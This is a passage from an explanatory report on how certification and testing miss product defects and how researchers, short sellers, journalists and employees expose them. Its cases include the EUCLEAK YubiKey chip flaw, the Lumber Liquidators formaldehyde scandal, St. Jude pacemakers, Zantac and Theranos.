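The chip must therefore keep k as secret as the key itself. Infineon's software computed k⁻¹ with a version of Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions whose duration depended on the numbers involved. The software first multiplied k by another random number to disguise it, but that number was too small to hide k reliably. Roche held a probe near the chip to record its electromagnetic field, which showed how long each division took, and he could work out k from those timings.

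A YubiKey never reveals its private key, so Roche could not use one to check his theories about how the software worked. He bought a smart card with a similar Infineon chip that let him load his own key. Because he knew the key, he could tell which features of the signal carried information. He worked out the attack on the card and then repeated it on a YubiKey.

The basic equipment cost about €10,000, including a computer. Roche also used an oscilloscope that added some €30,000, but thought the cheaper one would have been enough. The project took two years, with long pauses. He gave it up in the summer of 2023 after a failed attempt, returned to it early in 2024, and had a working attack by March. The attacker must open the device, spend a few minutes with it, and then run about a day of computation. NinjaLab advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because these still protect against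 fake login pages, a far more common danger.

The evaluators may have missed the flaw because specialists thought this version of Euclid's algorithm was safe. Roche found no earlier published attack on it, and he quotes a 2020 paper by other researchers that treated it as safe for that reason. An evaluator who worked through the known attacks would have had no reason to try this one. This only partly excuses the evaluators, because Roche noticed early on that the step took a varying amount of time, which surprised him in such a sensitive calculation, and an evaluator with the same equipment could have noticed it too.

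Roche informed Infineon, the device makers and the German and French certification authorities, BSI and ANSSI, on 19 April 2024, and published his findings on 3 September. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's software with its own and released the change on 6 May. Infineon had a working correction by late July and offered Roche a corrected chip to test. Although he had found the flaw without privileged access, he declined because it would be hard to confirm without the source code that Infineon had made the change it described. He left that check to the accredited laboratories, which see the source code.

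According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI later issued new certificates for three Infineon computer-security chips with updated software and was still examining other products that use Infineon chips. It had already announced that the German identity card was not vulnerable. BSI told the news site that manufacturers inform their own customers about updates where necessary. The owner of an affected device would therefore depend on a chain of suppliers to learn that the certificate had been wrong.

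### Certified products in bulk

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, studied how often certified products turn out to be flawed, which famous cases do not show. They wrote software that collects the public documents behind Common Criteria certificates and matches each product's maker, name and version with entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the American government's list of publicly known security flaws. Their data covered 5,356 certificates, of which 1,631 were still active.

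The software linked 362 of the products, about 7 percent, to at least one known flaw, and found 3,114 flaws in total. Of these, 59 percent became public after the product's certification. The other 41 percent were already public. Evaluators did not necessarily ignore them, because a vendor may have fixed a flaw without the documents mentioning it. But in one case, a vendor did not fix three flaws until three years after certification, although all three were public before the product was certified.

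Products with higher assurance levels tended to have somewhat less severe flaws, but hardly fewer of them. The correlation between assurance level and the average severity of a product's flaws was −0.28, and with the number of flaws it was −0.02, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. Stricter evaluation may prevent some of the worst faults. The pattern could also arise because vendors seek the higher levels for simpler products, or because researchers examine some kinds of product more closely than others.

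Two of the researchers checked the matching by hand for 100 products and found 89 percent of the matches correct. Some of the flaws may also lie in parts of a product that the certificate never covered. The database's omissions are a larger problem. For smart cards, the kind of product EUCLEAK affects, it held only two distinct flaws, affecting 23 certificates, and the researchers excluded these products from most of their analysis. The chip industry does not use the database as its main channel for reporting flaws. Janovsky and colleagues therefore regard their count as a lower bound, and a category with few recorded flaws could be secure or merely unexamined.

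Janovsky and colleagues' tool is more directly useful once someone has found a flaw, because it shows which other certified products share the faulty part. In June 2017 an Austrian organisation sent the other EU countries a notice about ROCA that listed two affected products. Estonia's government learned only in early September, shortly before elections with online voting, that its national identity cards used chips with the same fault. The tool links ROCA directly to 16 certificates and finds another 119 that refer to those 16. But an automatic search starting from the Austrian notice would have missed the Estonian card, because the card contained a different chip. An expert would have had to realise that the two chips shared a software library.

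### Why evaluators miss flaws

Patel's taxonomy, published in October 2026, sorts recurring evaluation failures into nine classes. Seven arise from decisions the vendor controls, such as claiming features the product lacks or writing untested instructions. The other two are inherent in the system: a certificate describes the product at one moment, and the search for vulnerabilities has limits.

In the evaluations Patel knows best, the evaluator begins that search by looking in public sources for known weaknesses that might apply to the product, then tests whether they do. The evaluator assumes an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. The high-level evaluations of chips like Infineon's assume a far more capable attacker, but they still missed ROCA. The depth of the search depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time. A certified terminal for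 entering bank-card PINs failed because nobody had thought of cutting a small hole in the case and attaching a paperclip to a wire inside.

Evaluators also test less thoroughly where testing is difficult. Many network devices both receive connections and start them. An evaluator can easily test how a device responds to a connection from the laboratory's computer, but may need improvised tools to make the device start one under controlled conditions. The certificate records a pass for both behaviours, but not which one was tested less. Patel thinks this problem is harder in machine learning, because evaluators work through lists of claimed features, and nobody can list everything a trained model does.

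Patel's account explains how evaluations fail, but not how often. It relies on public documents and on his own experience at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and he was least involved in vulnerability analysis. Janovsky and colleagues supply the numbers he lacks, but their data cover only the certificates and the flaws that later became public. Neither he nor they can count undiscovered flaws.

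### When the test creates the defect

A test that differs from the official one can also have its own errors. In September 2019 Valisure, an online pharmacy in Connecticut that tested the medicines it sold, asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to have ranitidine withdrawn. Millions of people took this heartburn medicine, best known as Zantac. Valisure reported that each tablet contained more than two million nanograms of NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer in humans. The FDA's acceptable daily intake was 96 nanograms.

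Valisure's instrument separates chemicals as vapours, so the laboratory had heated the samples to 130°C. The ranitidine molecule contains both of the chemical groups needed to form NDMA, and heat helps them combine, so most of the NDMA measured had probably formed during the test. Valisure was aware of this problem, and its petition also described tests at body temperature. In those tests, the laboratory detected NDMA only after adding large amounts of nitrite, a salt found in cured meat, to artificial stomach fluid.

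The FDA used a method that separates chemicals in a liquid and needs no such heating. It found thousands of times less NDMA than Valisure had reported. Many samples were within the acceptable limit, but others exceeded it. In November 2019, the agency compared the amounts to those in grilled or smoked meat.

The Volkswagen and Infineon findings were better protected against this kind of error. The West Virginia team had compared its instruments with a regulator's laboratory equipment, and the BMW served as a rough control. Roche had practised on a card whose key he already knew. For ranitidine, the FDA provided the equivalent safeguard within weeks by measuring the same tablets with a method that would not produce NDMA.

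The FDA still asked manufacturers to withdraw all ranitidine from the American market on 1 April 2020, after further tests prompted by outside laboratories showed that NDMA built up in the tablets over time. This happened even in normal storage, and faster in warm conditions such as a hot delivery van. Many of the samples the agency tested were acceptable, but neither the FDA nor a patient could know how long a particular packet had been stored, or at what temperature. Valisure had vastly overstated the contamination in its headline figure, but it was right that the ranitidine molecule was unstable, and its petition started the investigation that confirmed this.

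Whether the contamination harmed anyone remains in dispute. In a small FDA trial published in 2021, 18 healthy volunteers did not excrete more NDMA after taking ranitidine than after taking a placebo. In December 2022, a federal judge in Florida rejected the plaintiffs' scientific evidence on cancer. GSK, which developed Zantac, still agreed in October 2024 to pay up to $2.2 billion to settle about 80,000 state court cases, without admitting liability. It also agreed to pay $70 million to settle a suit that Valisure had brought on the government's behalf, under a law that gives private accusers a share of the proceeds. A laboratory independent of the manufacturer can therefore still have a financial interest in finding a defect, either through a suit like this one or because investors paid for its tests.

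## Defects revealed by short sellers and journalists

A short seller borrows shares in a company, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. The short seller keeps the difference if the price falls, but faces a potentially unlimited loss if it rises. An activist short seller sells the borrowed shares, then publishes damaging findings about the company to make the price fall sooner.

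Short sellers can profit from tests that nobody else has much reason to fund. A family buying a floor gains too little from a laboratory test to order one, and a manufacturer does not want to publicise a bad result. Universities and charities have to raise the money, as the ICCT did for the Volkswagen road tests. A short seller can recover the cost from other investors in the stock market. Whitney Tilson, a hedge fund manager, spent $5,000 testing three samples of flooring. He and his investors later made more than $4 million from the fall in the retailer's shares, as Tilson recounts in *Lessons From a Short Seller*, an article promoting his investment newsletter.

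### Lumber Liquidators

The retailer was Lumber Liquidators, an American chain whose share price had risen from $13 in 2011 to $119 in 2013. It bought much of its cheaper flooring in China. This flooring has a core of glued wood particles or layers, and some cheap glues give off formaldehyde, a gas that irritates the eyes and lungs and can cause cancer. California limits formaldehyde emissions from these cores and requires independent certification that they comply. The company's president, Rob Lynch, said its suppliers either held this certification or bought their cores from mills that did, according to FreightWaves' *Import safety spotlight shines on Lumber Liquidators*.

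In 2013 Xuhua Zhou, a private investor in Los Angeles who had dropped out of a doctoral programme in finance, noticed a surge in the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the goods. He wondered whether the company was saving money at the expense of safety. He had grown up in China and had experience researching suppliers there, the magazine Financial Advisor reported. After finding customers' complaints online, he bought flooring in California and paid an accredited laboratory to test it.

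Zhou published his findings on Seeking Alpha on 20 June 2013. One product labelled compliant measured 0.17 parts per million of formaldehyde, 3.4 times the limit of 0.05, according to Wood Floor Business' *Lumber Liquidators Stock Drops 11% After Formaldehyde Report*. Zhou also wrote to the head of CARB, which sets the limit.

The evidence was still thin. A day later, an investor using the name wanna974 (2013) described the same tests in *LUMBER LIQUIDATORS HLDGS INC* and disclosed a financial stake. Only one of three Chinese samples had failed. A second laboratory had confirmed the failure using flooring from the same package, but the investor conceded that the failure might be a "near-meaningless oversight". The failed sample was also engineered flooring, which has a real wood surface, while the later scandal concerned laminate, which has a plastic one.

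Tilson first suspected illegal sourcing, which he thought might explain why the company's margins had doubled. Federal agents had raided its headquarters in September 2013 over illegally logged Russian timber. He bet against the shares in October and presented his case at an investors' conference in November, hoping that someone who knew more would contact him. A few months later, a man who had run a flooring factory in China told him that Lumber Liquidators would buy only at prices about 10 percent below his own. The man believed that other factories could charge so little only by using illegal, formaldehyde-laden materials. Tilson's three laminate samples emitted two to six times the legal limit for formaldehyde. His first suspicion was also right, as the company later admitted importing illegal timber and agreed to pay more than $13 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's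 *Lumber Liquidators Inc. Pleads Guilty to Environmental Crimes*.

Meanwhile, an environmental group, Global Community Monitor, had read Zhou's post and started testing with a lawyer, Richard Drury. They bought more than 150 boxes of laminate and sent them to three laboratories. Every sample of the company's Chinese-made laminate exceeded the formaldehyde limit, on average by a factor of six to seven. Its American-made laminate had acceptable levels, as did flooring from two competitors, so the test itself was unlikely to be causing the failures. Short sellers helped fund the group. One firm affiliated with them, Sunshine Park, joined the group's lawsuit and, with its affiliates, paid for extensive testing, according to Global Community Monitor's *Court Throws Out Lumber Liquidators' Lawsuit Against Environmental Group*.

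Tilson took the story to "60 Minutes", the CBS News programme, because it had a national audience and resources that he lacked. The producers bought 31 boxes of Chinese-made laminate in five states outside California and sent samples to two certified laboratories. Only one sample complied, and some were more than 13 times over the limit, according to the programme's script, CBS News' *Lumber Liquidators linked to health and safety violations* (2015). Investigators with hidden cameras also posed as buyers at three mills in the Chinese city of Changzhou. Employees at all three said that they used cores with more formaldehyde for Lumber Liquidators, saving the company 10 to 15 percent, and falsely labelled the flooring as compliant. The programme aired on 1 March 2015.

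### The company's objections

Laboratories test a finished plank against California's limit by stripping off the surface and measuring emissions from the core. Tom Sullivan, the company's founder and chairman, told "60 Minutes" that people did not use the flooring in that state and that the law did not require the company to test finished products this way. Lynch added that the surface sealed in most of the formaldehyde, so customers were exposed to only a small fraction of the reported levels. WGBH (2015) reported that CARB officials agreed the surface reduced emissions, but they regulated the core so that emissions would be low whatever a manufacturer made from it.

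Stripping the plank is a reasonable way to check the label, but it gives a poor estimate of what a family breathes. Sullivan's objection was therefore a fair warning about the health claims, but not evidence that the labels were accurate. A viewer who heard "13 times the limit" could easily have mistaken it for a measurement of the air in a room.

The company also said that independent tests in late 2014 had found every randomly selected core from the three factories compliant, according to The Harlem Valley News' *Lumber Liquidators sold illegal flooring, '60 Minutes' says*. But it already had reason to distrust one of its suppliers, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lumber Liquidators Enters into Corporate Resolution for Securities Fraud* later revealed. When employees visited that supplier in August 2014 to collect samples, all but one of the products made in front of them passed the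 stripped test. Samples from a pallet made before they arrived, labelled as having non-compliant cores, failed. The factory could evidently make compliant flooring while the customer was watching, so tests on boards made during a visit were weak evidence of the quality of boards in the shops.

CARB had known of failures for more than a year before the broadcast. Its inspectors began collecting samples in the company's California shops in September 2013, three months after Zhou's letter, although no public account establishes that he prompted them. CARB told the company in 2013 and 2014 that samples had failed, and the company's own tests of the same products gave similar results. Although Zhou published first, CARB may have been the first to find the fault in the laminate.

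The laboratory that had tested Lumber Liquidators' samples also worked for "60 Minutes". It secretly told the company about the programme's results and let an employee photograph them. The company therefore knew the results before the broadcast, but the morning after it, the company still told investors that it complied with California's rules. The SEC (2019), the American securities regulator, found that the company had cited third-party tests as proof of compliance when it knew that its largest Chinese supplier had failed such tests. In 2019 Lumber Liquidators admitted knowingly filing a false statement and agreed to pay $33 million in criminal and regulatory penalties.

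### How dangerous was the flooring?

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tested the flooring that "60 Minutes" had found to emit the most formaldehyde. It then asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to estimate the health effects. The CDC's report of 10 February 2016 predicted two to nine extra cancer cases per 100,000 people exposed to the highest levels all day, every day, for two years.

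That estimate was too low. The CDC had used the wrong ceiling height in its model, apparently because it had not converted feet to metres, according to Retraction Watch's *CDC fixes major error in flooring risk report* (2016). The modelled rooms held too much air, so the calculated formaldehyde concentrations were about a third of the correct values. The corrected range was six to 30 extra cases, and the agency now expected that exposure might irritate anyone, not only people with existing breathing problems. Neither its staff nor its reviewers had noticed the mistake. The CDC (2016) credited a private individual with spotting it, while Bloomberg News reported that "60 Minutes" had alerted the agency.

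Even the corrected cancer risk was small compared with the ordinary lifetime risk of cancer, which the American Cancer Society put at up to 50,000 in 100,000. By June 2016 the company had tested the air in more than 17,000 customers' homes and had laboratories examine the floors from about 1,300 of them. None exceeded the guideline for remedial work, according to CPSC's *Lumber Liquidators Laminate Flooring*. The company ran this programme itself, though it used certified outside laboratories. The labels were false, as reported, but the danger was smaller than the headline multiples suggested.

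The legal outcomes were also mixed. The company paid $2.5 million to settle claims that flooring labelled as compliant had exceeded the state limits, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Lumber Liquidators pays $2.5 million to settle California clean air claims*. But the environmental group and Sunshine Park lost their suit accusing the company of failing to warn Californians about formaldehyde. The court ruled that their evidence did not support the claims, according to FloorDaily's *Lumber Liquidators Announces Final Resolution In Proposition 65 Lawsuit*. A separate settlement with consumers provided $22 million in cash and $14 million in store vouchers, the Associated Press reported in *Lumber Liquidators Plans $36M Settlement in Flooring Cases* (2017). It covered 760,000 customers, so the average was less than $50 each.

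Lumber Liquidators stopped selling Chinese-made laminate in May 2015, almost two years after Zhou's post. Tilson dropped his bet against the company that December. In slides reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Why Tilson Is Again… Short Lumber Liquidators In A Word* (2016), he explained that he had received information suggesting that senior managers had not known about the formaldehyde, and that he now considered the company "sloppy and naive, but not evil". He bet against it again in March 2016, partly because of the CDC's correction, but still thought the managers had been unaware. The company's later admissions about its failed tests make that view hard to sustain. Tilson's readiness to withdraw an accusation counts in his favour, although he had already profited from most of the fall in the share price.

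### St. Jude Medical and its pacemakers

As investors, Zhou and Tilson had to hire technical experts, but in the St. Jude Medical case the experts went looking for an investor. MedSec, a company founded in 2015 to study the security of medical devices, examined the products of four manufacturers and judged St. Jude's by far the most vulnerable. St. Jude's products included pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with electric shocks. A home transmitter called Merlin@home collects data from the implant by radio and sends it to the patient's doctor.

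St. Jude had an email address for researchers to report flaws, but MedSec did not use it. It approached Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, which licensed the research and tied MedSec's pay to its own profits from betting against St. Jude's shares. In a report published on 25 August 2016, they warned that an attacker could make implants malfunction or drain their batteries, according to SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Discloses Medical Device Flaws as Part of Investment Strategy*. They called for a recall and predicted that St. Jude might lose almost half its revenue for about two years. The shares fell by as much as 10 percent that day, then recovered part of the loss after the company called the accusations "absolutely untrue".

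Researchers at the University of Michigan then disputed some of the evidence. The report had presented error messages as signs of a successful attack, but the Michigan team produced the same conditions without any security fault. Pressman (2016) writes in *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* that the team's leader, Kevin Fu, called the evidence inconclusive but did not call the report false. St. Jude sued MedSec and Muddy Waters for defamation.

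For their defence, Muddy Waters' lawyers hired another security firm, Bishop Fox, which assembled a team of outside specialists. MedSec's most serious claim was that a modified home transmitter could send harmful commands to an implanted defibrillator without anyone first making close contact with the patient. The team confirmed this by installing MedSec's software on a second home transmitter and repeating the attack. A member of the team describes the work in Cryptography Engineering's *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, and notes that MedSec had not claimed to have found a way to take over patients' transmitters through the internet. Bishop Fox was working for one side in a lawsuit, but its experts described their work in a public report, so others could check it.

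On 9 January 2017, the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security confirmed that the transmitter had flaws that could put patients at high risk if someone exploited them (Mezher, 2017, *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices*). They added that an attacker would need considerable skill and that they knew of no attacks. St. Jude, which the healthcare company Abbott had bought the week before, released a fix the same day. The FDA advised patients to keep using the transmitter because its benefits outweighed the risk.

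Mezher's *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (2017) reports that Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in August 2017. The recall involved a visit to the doctor for a software update of about three minutes, and Abbott and the FDA advised against replacing the implants. Muddy Waters had therefore been right that the devices needed correction. Its most serious technical claim held up much better than the published proof or its forecast of lost sales, which far overstated the commercial damage.

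### Profiting from an unreported flaw

Security researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw and give it time to prepare a correction before they publish. Thomas Roche, for example, told Infineon about the flaw in its chips more than four months before he published. MedSec broke with this custom, which started a dispute that continued even after its findings were confirmed.

MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, feared that St. Jude would "sweep this under the rug" if her company approached it directly. She argued that patients had a right to know about the risk, and that only a public attack on the company would make it act. Bone acknowledged that researchers would criticise the method, and MedSec admitted that the arrangement was good for its business. Its report left out many technical details, which made the claims harder to verify but also less useful to attackers.

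Critics objected that patients learned of a danger before a remedy was available. A frightened patient might unplug a transmitter that alerts doctors to a heart problem, and be harmed more by the warning than by any hacker. Tying a researcher's pay to a fall in the share price also rewards alarming claims. Robert Graham, a security expert, said the report contained spin and outright lies, and thought it was designed to scare investors in the short term.

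Part of the disagreement is about whether St. Jude would have responded to a private report, which nobody can know. After the publicity, correcting the transmitter took four and a half months and correcting the pacemakers took a year. Infineon had a working correction about three months after Roche's private notice, but changing the software in an implanted device requires more caution and the FDA's approval.

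The conflict of interest is easier to judge. Patients benefit if the manufacturer fixes a flaw quietly and soon, but a short seller profits by surprising other investors with it. MedSec could have told the FDA without trusting St. Jude, but an official warning or an early fix might have removed the surprise. Billy Rios, who also researches medical devices, declined to take sides and advised manufacturers to build better security programmes rather than depend on "the goodwill of strangers".

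In the flooring case, Tilson saw a "confluence of interest" rather than a conflict between his work as an investor and exposing a company that was harming its customers, according to Business Insider's *What happened with Lumber Liquidators is a perfect example*. His view is more persuasive for flooring than for pacemakers, because publishing a formaldehyde reading does not help anyone poison a house, and the company and the regulator already knew of the failures.

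### A fruit net submitted as an implant

Journalists can also test the certifier. Jet Schouten, a Dutch television reporter, took the plastic net from a bag of mandarin oranges and presented it as a new vaginal mesh, an implant that supports pelvic organs that have slipped out of place. She submitted a technical file for it to European notified bodies, and three indicated that they could approve it, though none issued a certificate. Her experiment became part of the Implant Files, an investigation of medical devices that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its partners published in November 2018.

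Such a sting is useful because the tester knows the right answer beforehand. In an ordinary investigation, a certifier can argue that the product was sound when examined or that the manufacturer deceived it later, but nobody could argue that a fruit net was a safe implant. Schouten's result is good evidence that a convincing file could get an unsuitable product through the early stages of review, and that a manufacturer free to choose its certifier could find one willing to help. PIP had exploited the same reliance on documents with real implants.

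But a favourable early response is weaker evidence than a certificate, since a later factory audit or a request for samples might have exposed the net. Three responses also cannot establish how often European certifiers made such mistakes, because a reporter looking for a lenient certifier has no reason to approach a representative selection. To estimate a failure rate, someone would have to submit many sound and defective files and count both the wrongful approvals and the wrongful rejections.

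The sting also did not show whether the meshes already on sale were dangerous. A careless certifier may have approved mostly good products, because many manufacturers do their own tests and want to avoid injuring patients. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, examined the technical files of real mesh implants and found shortcomings. These left gaps in the evidence that the implants were safe, but did not show that they were dangerous. Manufacturers said they were improving the files, and some reported that their notified bodies had since re-audited them and found the documents compliant.

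RIVM also tested mesh products in the laboratory. Cultured cells reacted mildly to one product, which the body partly absorbs. RIVM concluded that this result, combined with the manufacturer's more extensive tests before approval, gave no indication of harm. It questioned whether the cell test was suitable for partly absorbable implants. Such tests can reveal a harmful material, but they cannot replace years of follow-up in patients.

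### What each channel can and cannot find

A short seller needs a company with publicly traded shares and a defect serious enough to affect their price. Short sellers therefore have little reason to investigate a dangerous product from a private company or a minor product from a huge one. Journalists can investigate either, but they need a story that their audience will follow. Television viewers are more likely to follow a story about children playing on a toxic floor than one about a timing flaw in a chip. Both short sellers and journalists also tend to find defects late, because a short seller often starts with an unusual profit and a reporter with a complaint or a tip, and by then the product has been on sale for a while.

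Zhou and Tilson could read accounts, and the rise in profit led them to a physical defect that no certificate mentioned. That skill would not have helped with St. Jude, whose accounts contained no sign of weak security. The "60 Minutes" team could find insiders and film inside factories, which gave it evidence of intent that no laboratory could supply. Journalists depend heavily on insiders, as they did in exposing the blood-testing company Theranos. Short sellers and journalists usually have to hire technical experts, and the leak from the flooring laboratory shows that a hired expert may have other loyalties.

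Both also risk being sued, even when they are right. Lumber Liquidators sued Global Community Monitor, and a court dismissed the case. A short seller also risks prosecutors treating a misleading report or a badly timed trade as market manipulation. Reporters who go undercover can face legal trouble for their methods even if their story is true. In the 1990s a jury ordered the broadcaster ABC to pay the supermarket chain Food Lion $5.5 million after its reporters got jobs there under false pretences. An appeal court eventually reduced the award to $2, but few small news organisations could afford such a lawsuit.

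Short sellers have a more obvious reason than journalists to raise false alarms, since they can profit from a frightening claim before anyone checks it. However, they lose money if the market does not believe them, and readers know about the bet when the sellers disclose it. A journalist's interest in a dramatic story is less visible. In 1986 "60 Minutes" reported on Audi cars that supposedly accelerated by themselves, but three years later federal investigators concluded that drivers had mostly pressed the wrong pedal. The programme's flooring report was stronger, largely because it included tests by two laboratories and admissions from the factories, and other people had obtained similar results.

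A financial interest, disclosed or not, does not determine whether a measurement is correct. The useful safeguard in both the flooring and pacemaker cases was that other people could repeat the test. CARB bought its own samples from the same shops, and the FDA could examine St. Jude's devices. Both regulators, which had no stake in the share price, then confirmed the central accusation in each case and corrected the exaggerations around it.

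### Activist short selling since 2025

This channel depends on a small number of firms and the people who run them. In January 2025 Nathan Anderson announced that he was closing Hindenburg Research, then probably the best-known activist short seller. He said no particular threat or illness had prompted the decision, and described the work as all-consuming. His team had only 11 people. In 2020 Hindenburg revealed that the electric truck maker Nikola had filmed a truck rolling down a hill to make it appear to drive under its own power. A jury convicted Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022, and President Trump pardoned him in March 2025.

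Short selling had already become harder. A long rise in share prices makes it costly to bet against companies, even those with real problems. Jim Chanos, famous for betting against the energy company Enron before its collapse, announced in November 2023 that he would close his hedge funds, which had shrunk from several billion dollars to less than $200 million. In July 2024 American prosecutors charged another well-known short seller, Andrew Left, with fraud, alleging that he had made quick profits by trading against his own public recommendations. Left denied wrongdoing.

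Other short sellers kept publishing reports after Hindenburg closed. Muddy Waters published one on the advertising technology company AppLovin in March 2025, and Viceroy Research attacked the mining group Vedanta that July. But nobody has a duty to replace a firm that closes, and short sellers pick their own targets, so a regulator that relied on them to find hidden defects could not choose which products they examined.

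## Defects revealed by employees

In the flooring scandal, laboratories could measure formaldehyde, but only factory employees could say that the false labels were deliberate. A laboratory that finds too much of a chemical cannot tell whether the manufacturer cheated, trusted a bad supplier or made one poor batch. For the same reason, the West Virginia researchers could not say whether Volkswagen's emissions were the result of fraud. An employee who was told to cheat, or who saw an email about it, can often say that it was deliberate.

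Employees also see the original records before anyone tidies them for an inspector. PIP's auditors read a file that named the approved gel, but the workers who mixed the gel knew what was actually in it. Employees can also tell inspectors where to look. Inspectors have only a few days on site and too many documents to read, so a tip about one machine or raw material can determine whether they find anything.

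Employees supplied this kind of knowledge about the blood-testing company Theranos, the drug maker Ranbaxy and the carmaker Daihatsu.

### Theranos and its certified laboratory

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, promising to run a full range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. In autumn 2013 the company began testing customers of the Walgreens pharmacy chain. Its laboratory in Newark, California, held a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, the federal rules on laboratory quality. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which enforces those rules, mainly checks a laboratory's staff, procedures and records. The FDA, which approves medical devices, generally did not review tests that a laboratory had developed for its own use at that time, so Theranos could give patients results from its own machine, the Edison, without FDA approval.

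Theranos's Edison device never ran more than 12 types of test. The company ran the others on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified, according to *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the appeal court's opinion in the later fraud case. When CMS inspected the laboratory in December 2013, it found less serious violations than it did two years later, Fortune (2016) reported. Prosecutors give one possible reason in *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (Colthurst, Yelovich and Volkar, 2023), which says Holmes had led the inspectors along a route that included only the other manufacturers' machines. Theranos later pointed out that CMS had not found that the company improperly hid the laboratory containing its own devices.

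### What Cheung and Shultz saw

Erika Cheung joined Theranos's laboratory in October 2013, soon after graduating from university, and part of her job was quality control. Before testing patients' blood, a worker runs a sample whose correct value is known, and the machine passes if its result falls within an acceptable range. Cheung testified that about one in four of these checks failed across the Edison system. Keown (2016), in *Federal Report Reveals Theranos Devices Often Failed Accuracy Requirements*, reported that CMS later examined the records and found that 29 percent of the Edison checks in October 2014 had fallen outside the company's own limits. Cheung had left six months before those checks, so the figures cover different periods, but their similarity makes her estimate more credible.

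In November 2013 an Edison failed its vitamin D checks, and the laboratory's rules barred Cheung from using it on a patient's sample. A colleague left out some of the readings, the machine passed, and the laboratory tested the patient's blood on it. Cheung accepted that a laboratory may discard an outlier. But Theranos had not defined what counted as one or made anyone responsible for deciding, according to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*. Almost any machine will pass if workers can drop the readings that disagree with the expected answer.

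Her colleague Tyler Shultz found a similar practice in the studies meant to validate new tests. His grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the company's board. On 11 April 2014, Tyler Shultz emailed Holmes to complain that the company had doctored research and ignored quality-control failures. She passed the email to the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, who belittled Tyler Shultz's mathematics and knowledge of laboratory science, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*.

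The employees also knew how the company handled proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends samples to laboratories and compares their results. Federal rules require laboratories to treat these samples the same way as patients' blood. Theranos staff had tested some on both the Edison and a commercial machine and got different results. Fierce Biotech's *WSJ* reports that when they asked Balwani which results to report, he told them to stop using the Edison for these samples. He wrote in an email to Holmes that the "samples should have never run on Edisons to begin with".

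The outside body would have learned only that a well-established commercial machine worked, while some patients' results came from the Edison. Volkswagen's cars had likewise passed a test of emissions controls that did not operate on the road. West Virginia's researchers could discover this by driving the cars outside the test laboratory, but nobody outside Theranos could get an Edison to test.

### Who exposed Theranos first?

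Shultz was arguably the first to detect the problem. In April 2014, he used an alias to file a formal complaint about Theranos's testing practices with New York State's health department. The department forwarded it to CMS, according to Quartz's *Theranos, one of the world's most hyped health care startups*. This was the earliest known report to an outside authority, but it had no visible result for more than a year.

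The newspaper investigation began separately, when Adam Clapper, a pathologist who blogged about his field, doubted the company's claims and called John Carreyrou, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. Clapper put him in touch with another sceptic, and Carreyrou then found sources who had worked at Theranos, including its departing laboratory director, according to Chief Executive's *Theranos, Elizabeth Holmes And Cult Of Personality CEOs*. The director, Adam Rosendorff, had resigned in November 2014 because he felt pressed to vouch for results he did not trust, and had taken steps to preserve evidence. Carreyrou later said he could not have broken the story without Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung, and described the latter two as corroborating sources, Michigan Public (2022) reported. Someone who gives more weight to the action that led to publication could reasonably call Rosendorff the first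 detector.

The Wall Street Journal's article *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* appeared on 15 October 2015 and cited an employee's complaint to regulators. CMS and the FDA had already made unannounced visits in August and September, according to prosecutors. Cheung told jurors that she too had complained to regulators and that their investigation followed (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). *U.S. health regulators probe Theranos complaints* (Johny, 2015) relayed a description of the CMS visit as part of a regular audit. CMS called it a "recertification and complaint survey", so it was apparently both a scheduled renewal and a response to complaints.

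### The inspection and its consequences

CMS finished the on-site work in November 2015. In January 2016 it told Theranos that failures in the laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy". According to *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), a letter CMS sent in March, the laboratory had not met five of the main conditions for its certificate.

The same letter describes how Theranos first proposed to limit the damage. It would void patients' results only from periods when the quality-control readings were especially erratic, judged by their coefficient of variation:

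CV = standard deviation of the readings / their average

Theranos calculated the coefficient of variation (CV) for groups of ten consecutive readings and set the threshold at 30 percent, which is very lenient. If a patient's true value is 30 and the errors follow a normal distribution, a machine with a CV of 30 percent will report less than 21 or more than 39 about one time in three. CMS also objected that the laboratory had not explained how it identified the erratic periods. Theranos later voided every Edison result from 2014 and 2015, a total of between 50,000 and 60,000.

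Theranos insisted that the inspection concerned how its laboratory was run, not its technology, according to FDAnews' *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*. Failed quality checks alone cannot show whether the technology was at fault, because careless staff can spoil the results of a good machine. Kingshuk Das, whom Holmes had hired as laboratory director to respond to CMS, reviewed two years of data and concluded that the Edison machines had apparently not worked from the start. Holmes blamed laboratory practices, but Das found that explanation unsatisfying.

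In July 2016 CMS moved to revoke the laboratory's certificate and bar Holmes from running a laboratory for two years. At her trial in 2021, Holmes conceded that the inspection report had vindicated the quality-control concerns that Cheung and Shultz raised in early 2014. The jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients. A second jury convicted Balwani of defrauding both investors and patients. The appeal court upheld their convictions in February 2025.

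### Ranbaxy's invented data

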